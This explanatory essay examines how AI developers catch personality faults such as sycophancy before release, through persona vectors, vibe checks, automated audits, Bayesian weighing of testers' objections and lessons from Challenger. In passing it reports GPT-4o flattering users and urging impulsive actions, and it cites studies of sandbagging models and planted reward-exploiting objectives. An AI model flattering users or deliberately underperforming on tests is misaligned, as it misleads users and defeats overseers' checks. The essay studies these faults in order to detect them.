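**v** = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

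The developer then gives an old and a new version of the model the same ordinary prompts, with no instruction about flattery, and averages the activations of each. The change in the trait is the distance between these averages in the direction of **v**:

shift = (**m**_new − **m**_old) · **v** / |**v**|

where **m**_new and **m**_old are the averages for the two versions and |**v**| is the length of the vector.

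This example uses invented numbers and only two activations, where a real model has thousands. Suppose the flattering answers average (5, 2) and the candid ones (1, −1). The persona vector is the difference between them, (4, 3), and its length is √(16 + 9), or 5. On ordinary prompts, the old version averages (2, 1) and the new one (3, 2), a difference of (1, 1). The shift along the persona vector is (1 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5, or 1.4.

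The candid and flattering answers are 5 units apart along this direction. The old version was 40% of the way from candid to flattering, and the new version is 68% of the way, a shift of 28 percentage points. Nobody had to read the answers or decide how much praise is too much to measure this, but someone still has to decide how large a shift matters.

This measurement can miss a change. If the new version in the same example had averaged (−1, 5), the difference from the old one would be (−3, 4), and the shift would be (−3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 5, which is zero. The model would have changed far more than in the original case, but in a direction unrelated to flattery. A developer would notice only if it also had a vector for the trait that had changed.

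### How well persona vectors work

Much of the evidence comes from *steering*, in which researchers add the vector to a model's activations as it writes and see whether the trait becomes stronger. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits this way in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Traits such as sycophancy and hyperbole were weak by default in both models but grew much stronger under steering. This suggests that the vectors capture something the models use, not just a coincidental pattern.

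Other traits hardly changed, often because the models already expressed them strongly. The method failed for some traits. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write answers when its instructions contained the word "evil", so the researchers had no examples from which to compute a vector. They eventually got one from a modified version of the model. A developer may likewise struggle to measure the traits it has trained a model hardest to avoid.

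To compare releases, a developer also needs a vector that keeps the same meaning in each. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in a model's training still steered the finished model. This is encouraging for a series of updates to one model, as with GPT-4o in 2025, but it is little evidence about a successor with a new base model, whose numbers could be arranged quite differently. The developer would have to compute the vector again for that successor, and the two measurements might not be comparable.

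Narrow fine-tuning, or training on a small, specific task, can unexpectedly change a model's whole character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work in which persona vectors predicted these changes and could be used to control them. The goblin habit was a similar but much milder accident. None of these studies followed a commercial model from one release to the next, so it isn't clear how well the method would detect the small shifts that matter to a product.

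A vector's accuracy also depends on the examples used to build it. A model told to flatter people will probably gush, so the vector may mostly capture gushing. It could then miss a model that politely agrees with everything, and users are more likely to mistake polite agreement for honesty.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside reviewers can't use it on most commercial models. The amount of computing it needs is modest for a large company. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a thorough study of one trait takes around 10 GPU-hours, which would come to about 530 for all 53 traits. Most of that time probably goes to steering the model at many strengths, which a developer who only wanted to track a trait could skip.

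### People and programs on the same fault

No study from 2026 seems to have given human testers and an automated method the same planted or known change and compared how often each finds it. So nobody can say with confidence whether an automated method would have done better than OpenAI's vibe check in April 2025.

The closest comparisons are indirect. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Some of those researchers later had AI agents investigate the same model. But the objective was to exploit flaws in the model's reward, not a change of manner, and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

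*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concluded that "detection is still best performed by humans". It concerned models that deliberately do badly on tests and used a single team of human investigators. Capable successors to the automated agents of late 2025 have since appeared, so this conclusion may no longer hold.

The comparison between VibeCheck and the 200 annotators is more relevant here because it dealt with style and tone. VibeCheck found most of what the annotators had found, using far fewer examples, but only the annotators noticed that ChatGPT might be making things up.

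Human testing is hard to study because a person who has learned the answer can't take the test again. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model for each tool, starting fresh each time. A company would need a new group of testers for each attempt, but it has only a few people with the right experience.

Still, a large developer could compare informal testing with automated methods by running both on the same pairs of models. Some testers would get two versions that differ in a known way, and others would get two copies of the same version without being told. The differing pairs would show how many faults each approach misses, and the identical pairs would show how many false alarms it raises. OpenAI could use HH and the version before it, if it found testers who didn't already know what happened with HH.

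*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which human auditors and an AI detector both assess a chatbot's answers. When they disagree, the system shows both verdicts instead of merging them. Showing both seems sensible for personality, since a disagreement may mean the person has noticed something the detector has no category for.

The comparisons in this table are rough, because no study has tested all five approaches on the same model.

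| | Hands-on testing | Paired comparison, such as VibeCheck | Personalised vibe-testing | Automated audit, such as Petri | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown faults | Good, if a tester raises the right subject | Good for visible differences that the prompts bring out | Limited by the chosen profile and criteria | Limited by the scenarios people write | Poor, because someone must name the trait first |
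| Rare faults | Poor, unless testers know where to look | Poor with small samples | Poor, unless the profile provokes the fault | Better, if a scenario provokes the fault | Poor, because an average can hide them |
| Long conversations | Possible but slow | Weak, because it compares single answers | Untested | Good for moderate lengths, but very long sessions look artificial | Possible in principle, but little evidence |
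| Repeatability | Low, because it depends on who tests and what they ask | Moderate, because new runs can propose different qualities | Fairly high once the company has saved the prompts | Moderate, because scores depend on the auditor and judge | High for updates to one model, uncertain for a new base model |
| Cost | Days of scarce expert time | Many calls to judge models, but little staff time | Many calls to judge models, and some work on profiles | Minutes of staff time for each scenario, plus computing | Around 10 GPU-hours for a thorough study of one trait, and access to the model's internals |
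| Explanation | Examples and reasons, but sometimes only a feeling | Names the quality and the model that shows more of it | Shows which qualities decided the verdict for one kind of user | Scored conversations that people can read | The size of a shift in one trait, without examples or a cause |

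## Should testers' impressions block a release?

Automated tests can confirm some of what testers notice, but a developer may have no suitable test ready when a tester objects. The developer could then let the objection block the release without other evidence, or treat it purely as advice. A compromise is to pause the release, investigate the objection, and have a named person decide whether to proceed.

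### The three positions

Zvi argues in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, his response to OpenAI's account of HH, that the testers should collectively be able to veto a release. He complains that OpenAI's evaluations "only test for particular things, not for worrisome things in general". An experienced person talking freely with the model may be the only check for problems the evaluations don't target.

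Good scores are also less reassuring when a developer has trained towards them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes how Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide that training. The blogger suspects Anthropic kept training until the model passed enough of the tests, in which case the released version was certain to pass them. Testers who see only the finished candidate can give a more independent opinion, but they would lose that independence if the company kept adjusting the model until they approved.

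Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, thinks OpenAI was naive to separate personality from safety when people were already discussing how chatbots can persuade users of false claims. If she is right, a personality flaw can be as good a reason to stop a launch as a failed safety test.

Hullman gives a good reason to treat testers' impressions as advice rather than as grounds to block a release. She thinks experts may notice subtle changes better than benchmarks or user votes do, but she doubts that the experts' judgements are stable, or informative about how risky an update is. People's sense of what is appropriate may shift as they learn what models can do, and it partly depends on the person.

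Testers may also use models differently from most people. Lambert says many people in leading laboratories work with cleverly written prompts or special model versions, which take them further from the average user's experience. Sean Goedecke writes on his own site that vibe checks are unreliable and that people often rely on pet questions, typically ones that other models get wrong. He doesn't trust formal scores either. He is fairly confident that big companies release a model only when they can point to evaluations on which it beats its competitors, which would mean that good and bad models alike launch with strong scores.

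Developers have mostly treated impressions as advice. OpenAI did so in April 2025, and Anthropic tells readers to take its staff's impressions of Mythos Preview as illustrative. When companies commit to halting a deployment, they usually tie the commitment to defined dangerous capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of a dozen companies' policies. Outsiders can repeat a capability test much more easily than they can check someone else's feeling that a model is off.

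Zvi's fallback position is close to the compromise. He says the company must at a minimum find out why the model feels off, and may then decide to launch anyway, but "If you don't know, then you definitely can't launch." Lambert quotes a similar rule from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. This is only a rule of thumb from business, but a company can at least use such a disagreement to decide where to look. OpenAI drew a related lesson from HH, that it needs "to be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing".

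None of them says that a named person should make the final decision. The argument for naming one comes from HH, because OpenAI has never said who approved the release. Someone who has to sign a written reason for overruling the testers will probably read their examples first. Anthropic's 24-hour review was partly similar. It had an automatic pause, an investigation and a decision by research leaders, but the pause happened whether or not anyone objected.

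### A worked example

How much an objection should count depends on how often testers are right. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 5% of candidate models have a serious personality fault. Testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 10% of the sound ones. The company also runs an A/B test. Faulty candidates pass it more often than sound ones (90% compared with 70%) because the usual fault is flattery, which users like. The table shows these rates applied to 2,000 candidates.

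| | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Testers object | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Testers object and the candidate passes the A/B test | 54 | 133 | 29% |

An objection therefore raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 24%. The model is still probably sound, but that doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If *B* is the cost of releasing a faulty model and *D* the cost of needlessly delaying a sound one, blocking pays when

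0.24 × *B* > 0.76 × *D*,

which means when *B* is more than about 3.2 times *D*. A company that considers a bad release ten times as harmful as a needless delay should block the model, even though it expects to be wrong three times out of four.

The good A/B result then raises the probability of a fault from 24% to 29%, because faulty models pass this test more often than sound ones. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. The objection multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A result lowers the probability of a fault only if sound models produce it more often than faulty ones. If 30% of faulty models and 90% of sound ones had passed the A/B test, a pass would have cut the probability from 24% to about 10%.

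If users tend to prefer flattery, as the experiments suggest, HH's good A/B results were no reason to dismiss testers who complained about the model's manner. The results could still be good evidence that HH was better at other things, and the release decision should account for what users would lose by waiting for those improvements.

The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent once we know whether a model is faulty, but they might not be. For example, testers might object to harmless warmth that users enjoy, so that 95% of the sound models they object to pass the A/B test. A pass would then leave the probability of a fault at 23%, almost where it was, and the company would still have no reason to ignore the objection.

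The numbers can also help estimate the value of a pause. Take 100 objections, of which 24 concern faulty models. Suppose an investigation does a tenth as much harm as a full delay, finds 18 of the 24 faults and clears every sound model. Let a needless full delay count as 1 unit of harm and a bad release as 5. Releasing every model causes 24 × 5, or 120, units of harm. Blocking every model causes 76. Pausing causes 7.6 from the short delays to sound models and 30 from the six missed faults, or about 38 in total.

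If a bad release causes a loss of 20 units, however, the missed faults alone cause a loss of 120, and blocking leads to a smaller loss than pausing. Pausing suits faults of moderate harm that an investigation can usually find. When the possible harm is very large, or nobody knows how to investigate, the release should stay blocked even if nobody can explain the objection.

### When an expert should override a formula

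Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1920s. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared specialists' informal judgement with statistical rules for predicting such things as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The rules have usually done at least as well as the specialists.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest studies comparing expert judgment with a simple formula. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist, scored prisoners in Illinois 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, and added up the scores. He then compared predictions based on this crude total with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right about 85% and 80% of the time, and Burgess's method was right about 86% of the time.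 When they predicted that he would break it, they were right about 30% and 51% of the time, and his method about 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while his method made a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found the same pattern. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared mechanical rules with specialists on 136 predictions. The rules were clearly more accurate in 46% of them, specialists were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%, and the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%.

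Recht argues that the rules of the comparison nearly guarantee that the formula will do at least as well as the expert. Both receive the same data, the question has a few possible answers, and the researcher scores both on their average performance. Suppose ten candidate models have identical test results and two of them are faulty. A common score is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of a fault and *y* is 1 for a faulty model and 0 for a sound one. A formula that predicts 0.2 for all ten has an average error of 0.16. An expert who predicts 1 for two models and 0 for the rest has an error of 0 if both guesses are right, but 0.2 if only one is. Because the test results are identical, the expert can beat the formula only by luck.

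As an exception, Meehl recognised that someone who knows a professor has just broken his leg should ignore a table showing that he goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes the general point that even a very sophisticated algorithm may not be able to replace people who have information missing from its data.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its testers had seen something in HH that the scores left out. Meehl's result is therefore a poor argument for following the scores in April 2025. It would be a stronger argument if a tester had read the same coding results as everyone else and just felt that they were too optimistic.

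People who have extra information don't always use it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which people typically misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. People also tend to discount an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Similarly, a company misled by one A/B test could start ignoring good ones.

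These studies mostly concern people who make the final decision, but a tester can contribute without making it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that experts may add information even when their predictions are poor. In the worked example, 76% of the testers' objections are wrong, but each objection raises the estimated probability of a fault almost fivefold. The company gains most by treating an objection as one more input, weighted by the testers' record.

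Meehl gave similar advice. He wrote that when a specialist insists a case is different, we should check how often the specialist has been right when saying so, and ignore the claim if the statistical table has done better.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that an expert's intuitive judgments are likely to be accurate when the environment is predictable enough to learn and the expert has had the opportunity to learn it. The expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Model testers meet the first condition to some extent, since faults such as flattery recur. It is doubtful that they meet the second, which requires them to find out whether their past objections were correct.

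Under a strict veto, any objection from a tester stops the release, so the model never reaches the public and testers may never learn whether they were right. Pausing the release to investigate has the further advantage of giving them an answer in at least some cases.

### Objections to giving testers power

Critics of a veto can say that taste is not accountable, because a tester can block months of work by reporting a feeling, while a failed test comes with a number and a method that others can examine. But formal evaluations also depend on taste, since somebody chose the prompts and decided what a good answer looks like. Hullman suspects that some of the noise in evaluations is unavoidable because their targets are poorly defined. A company can make testers more accountable by asking for the conversations that bothered them and recording each objection. It shouldn't require a full diagnosis,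 because informal testing is mainly needed for faults that testers can't yet name and measure.

Another worry is that **testers resist any change**. They know the old model well, and a new manner can feel wrong simply because it is new. Some users probably reacted this way to GPT-5, though *Adam Newgas's Shortform* attributes much of their anger to a botched launch with reduced limits.

This criticism is a claim about the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of sound models they object to. If the testers in the example objected to 30% of sound models instead of 10%, an objection would raise the probability of a fault only to about 10%, and blocking would be worthwhile only if a bad release did more than 9.5 times as much harm as a delay. If they objected to 60% of sound and faulty models alike, their objections would give no information about whether a model was faulty. Until a company has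 measured the rate, for instance by giving testers pairs of identical models, neither side can assume that the testers are merely conservative.

**A veto may also cause false alarms** that an advisory check would not. Testers might object more freely when an objection can stop a launch, or block a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. They might also object less, because a tester who knows that an objection will delay hundreds of colleagues may keep a vague doubt private. Nobody has published evidence on which effect is larger.

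Requiring testers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose two testers, each as reliable as the group in the example, judge independently, and only a joint objection counts. They will both object to 36 of the 100 faulty candidates and 19 of the 1,900 sound ones. A model they both object to has a 65% chance of being faulty, but 64 faulty models get through instead of 40. Real testers share training and opinions, so a second objection would add less evidence than this. A company could reasonably let one tester trigger a pause but require several to agree on a veto. Zvi's proposal depends on the testers' collective view.

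The most practical objection is that **a model is easy to roll back, so the company should release it and watch for problems**. Millions of users will find faults that a few testers can't, and OpenAI says real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. OpenAI replaced HH within days. If a company can reliably withdraw a bad model before it does much damage, a bad release may well do less than 3.2 times as much harm as a needless delay, in which case the example favours release. Releasing and watching is a sensible policy for a fault like the goblin habit.

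The argument for relying on a rollback is less convincing for HH, because a rollback restores the old software without undoing what users did in the meantime. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Fortune (2025) reported a warning that sycophancy can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health and finances. Connor Leahy, who works on AI safety, said that after the update he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day. He called this purely anecdotal, and it doesn't show that anyone came to harm, but a company watching its own usage figures would not have seen it.

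Even a very rare harm adds up quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot each day and its flattery leads one in a million of them to make a seriously harmful decision. That would harm 400 people in four days. Delaying the release by four days would make all 100 million wait for a somewhat better assistant, which is a real loss, but most of them would hardly notice it.

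Releasing the model to 1% of users first would cut the expected number harmed from 400 to 4. Zvi is wary even of this, and argues that a company shouldn't give volunteers an "alpha" version that it wouldn't release in general. That seems too strict, because it removes most of the reason for a trial. But a small release protects people only if the company watches for the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test of HH.

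HH was also unusually easy to catch because its flattery was so extreme. Milder flattery might continue for months, until users' attachment to the model made it hard to roll back.

### The missing record of false alarms

In most of the known cases where a company released a model despite objections from testers or reviewers, the objectors seem to have been right. HH flattered people and Bard gave dangerous advice. But the public learned about these objections because the releases went badly. When testers object to a model that turns out to be fine, journalists and the company have little reason to write about it.

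This selection could make mediocre testers look infallible. Suppose the company in the worked example ignored all 250 objections and released every model. Outsiders would eventually learn that 60 of the models were faulty and that the testers had objected to each one. They would probably never hear about the other 190 objections. The testers would seem to have been right every time, although only 24% of their objections were correct.

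Selection can also hide testers' successes, because if they quietly stop a flattering model, the public never sees it and they get no credit. A remark that a model feels "slightly off" also sounds far more prescient once everyone knows what was wrong. Hullman makes a similar allowance for OpenAI, because the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of specific harmful information.

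No developer appears to have published how often its testers objected to models that turned out to be sound. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much weight an objection deserves, and the 24% in the example could be far too high or too low for a real company.

A company would learn the number slowly from releases alone. If it releases five major updates a year, testers would object to fewer than one of them at the rates in the example. But engineers also make many versions that never reach users. The company could have testers judge those too and record their verdicts before seeing any scores, then compare the verdicts with what a thorough investigation of each version found.

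## What gives a check the power to stop a release

A record of false alarms would help a company judge how much weight its testers' objections deserve, but it wouldn't make anyone act on them. Google launched Bard despite its reviewers' written objections. Anthropic's 24-hour review, by contrast, kept most staff from using Mythos Preview until research leaders lifted the block. Much of the difference came from how each company had set up the decision.

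AI developers publish little about such arrangements. A much better-documented case of managers overruling worried experts comes from spaceflight.

### The burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the people involved.

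The engineers worried about the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had blown past the first of the two seals in a joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal too slowly.

When others on a conference call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he had no further data.

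Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, at first recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and after about half an hour the company recommended launching.

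Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

The engineers had correctly identified a serious risk, but they could not have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

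OpenAI put a similar burden of proof on the people who tested HH. By its own account, it asked whether their subjective doubts justified withholding an update with good results. It could instead have asked whether the results justified releasing an update that experienced testers doubted.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the worked example, an objection raised the probability of a fault to 24%, so nobody could have proved the model either faulty or sound. A company that releases a model unless it is 95% sure of a fault would go ahead, while one that must be 95% sure there is no fault would wait.

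Each policy implies a view about costs. With *B* and *D* again standing for the costs of a bad release and a needless delay, blocking a model whose probability of a fault is *p* pays when

*p* > *D* / (*B* + *D*).

Requiring 95% certainty of a fault before blocking a release makes sense only if a needless delay is 19 times as harmful as a bad release. If the bad release is 19 times as harmful, a 5% probability of a fault is enough to justify blocking. A company that puts the burden of proof on its testers may have adopted the 95% standard without comparing the two harms.

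The comparison with Challenger has limits. Nobody can undo a shuttle launch, whereas OpenAI replaced HH within days, so a chatbot's developer can reasonably accept more doubt. Boisjoly also had photographs of the soot, not just a feeling. And Thiokol's managers had a reason to think the seals would hold, because the seals had still worked in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that testers' objections could count without numerical evidence. It did not promise to hold a model until it had shown that the model's manner was sound, so part of the burden of proof still falls on testers.

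### Rules written in advance

If a stopping rule is written beforehand, people don't have to argue about the standard the night before a launch. NASA had such rules, called Launch Commit Criteria, but they didn't include the 53°F limit. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would expect to find the limit there, and that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if it had had this information.

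A list of rules can also lead people to ignore what isn't on it. On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right-hand booster. The crew didn't report the reading because NASA had no launch criterion for surface temperature. OpenAI was in a similar position with HH, since none of its blocking tests covered flattery.

A written rule gives little protection if one manager can waive it. In 1985, after finding erosion in a seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, could waive it and did for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials responsible for that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

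AI developers have written rules for stopping a release mainly for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's safety framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches a defined level of capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity.

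The other companies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly take the same approach. A model can be sycophantic toward all its users without coming near this kind of threshold.

On 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing HH, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment, according to Georgetown Law. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped HH, because a chatbot that overpraises business plans is very different from a tool for manipulating a population.

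No developer appears to have published a comparable threshold for personality. A threshold based on the fault itself would be hard to write, because testers are most useful for finding faults that nobody has defined. But a company could base the threshold on the number of testers who object, which it can count even if it can't yet measure the fault. For example, it could pause a release for three days whenever two of its ten testers object.

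### Who decides, and whom the testers report to

Testers have less power if they work for the people whose product they judge. At NASA's Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The Presidential Commission concluded that neither arrangement gave safety staff enough independence.

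OpenAI has since made a similar change to the team that ran the vibe check on HH. In August 2025, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the Model Behavior team would join Post Training, a larger group that improves models after their initial training. The team of about 14 researchers would report to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025). Joanne Jang, who had founded and led the team, left it to start another research group at the company.

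The people who had objected to HH therefore came to work for the person in charge of training the models they would assess, though he ran a research group rather than the product team that tracked how often users came back. The change could also help the testers prevent faults. Someone skilled at judging a model's style, working beside the engineers who set its rewards, might have noticed the goblins long before GPT-5.5 was ready.

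Chen made the same argument about safety staff in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety. According to The Next Web, he reasoned that safety staff would take part in decisions about a model from the start, not just in a final check before launch. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence. WIRED reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company and that his interim replacement, Saachi Jain, reported to Glaese.

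About two months later, Jain explained why OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. So a safety team that reports to research can still be part of a decision to hold back a flagship model. This doesn't show that the new structure helped, because that summer's security incidents had given OpenAI's leaders their own reasons for caution. The team probably also had poor test scores as evidence. Testers who have only an impression to offer need independence more, because a manager who dislikes their conclusion can dismiss it more easily.

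It is less clear who now runs OpenAI's checks for catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The dispute is about checks for dangerous capabilities, not checks on ChatGPT's manner.

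Staff may also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the agency told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB Report* found that this "did not reflect reality". Safety staff lacked resources, independence and authority, and they frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. Giving testers at an AI company a veto would likewise achieve little if they felt unable to use it.

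### Deadlines and targets

Testers need time to turn an impression into examples that others can check, and they may be getting less of it. In the July 2026 memo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to WIRED. On 10 April 2025, two weeks before HH's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. That report covered only safety tests, so it doesn't show that OpenAI also shortened the vibe check.

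Deadlines and important customers can make an objection harder to sustain. NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of high winds, and waiting for warmer seals would have delayed it again. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

A public deadline can't explain why OpenAI released HH. OpenAI says it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It could have held the update for a week without the public noticing. By contrast, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, when a delay was much more embarrassing.

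The figures a company uses to judge its leaders can have a similar effect even without a deadline. Turley's team watched how often people returned to ChatGPT, and the Code Orange memo later set a target for daily users. In the worked example, the break-even ratio was about 3.2, so a company that considered a bad release ten times as harmful as a needless delay had good reason to block the model. But if a manager's performance review reflects all the harm from a delay and only a quarter of the harm from a bad release, the manager's ratio is 2.5. This is below the break-even point, so the manager has a reason to release the model even if they fully understand the objection.

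Leaders may also see the benefits of a release more clearly than the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Anyone deciding whether to release HH would have had precise figures for its popularity but very little information about how it might affect vulnerable users.

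### Recording objections and answering them

The engineers' objections never reached the people who could have cancelled Challenger's launch. Thomas told the commission that he had not known about them, as did Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched that day if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

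Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had kept arguing for a delay after his company stopped recommending one. Others there told him the decision was not his concern and promised to pass on his views in an "advisory capacity". Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, then telephoned Aldrich, apparently without mentioning the seals. Putting one senior person in charge gives little protection if subordinates settle disagreements before that person hears of them.

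A developer could reduce this danger by sending testers' objections directly to whoever approves the release, along with the test scores and the conversations that worried the testers. The approver would have to reply in writing before the launch. Under this rule, whoever approved HH's release would have received the testers' Slack discussion of it.

OpenAI's dealings with the companion app Replika show that an informal concern can precede a lasting rule. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika should use the technology. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how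 much Krueger's tests contributed to the ban. The ban lasted for years, and when OpenAI wanted to relax it in October 2025, Altman had to say so publicly.

However, companies have a reason to avoid keeping such records. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by late 2025, and a written warning from its staff would be useful evidence for the families suing it. The companies most at risk from such evidence may therefore be the least likely to keep records voluntarily, and may prefer that testers raise their doubts in conversation.

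### What became of OpenAI's promise

In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. It promised to fix this by treating behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch.

The clearest improvement since then is in testing. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the August 2025 launch, quotes sycophancy results from OpenAI's system card. On a fixed set of messages designed to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

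The A/B result may be the more important one. In April, OpenAI used its A/B test to learn whether people liked HH. By August, it was also using A/B tests to measure how often a model flattered people, so user approval alone could no longer make a flattering model look good.

OpenAI also began to test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, a topic that in May was still a separate research project. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces an evaluation set for it, alongside a GPT-5 update launched on 3 October. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and by its own measurements, unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%.

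*GPT-5s Are Alive* is sceptical that such progress will last. It accepts that GPT-5's subtler flattery is a large improvement on the obnoxious kind, but warns that a developer who trains against one specific behaviour may eventually get a model that flatters people without their realising. The sycophancy score could then keep improving while the problem became harder for users and testers to notice.

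A better test acts as a gate only if a bad enough result stops the launch. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a sycophancy score that would stop one. Its system card for GPT-5.5 has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't compare results from one release to the next.

OpenAI promised to treat a list of concerns as launch-blocking, including reliability, deception and personality. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over reliability and deception, but there is no known case of it blocking a launch over personality.

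There is less evidence about the other commitments. OpenAI promised a volunteer "alpha" phase only "in some cases", so a launch without one doesn't break the promise. The early access to GPT-5.5 doesn't clearly count as an alpha phase, because partners were given the model to try on their own work. OpenAI also committed to explicit approval of model behaviour, but the public record doesn't show who approved the behaviour of GPT-5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

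In July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. The GPT-5 figures partly address the first complaint but not the second, because OpenAI ran the tests itself.

### Pressure from the attorneys general

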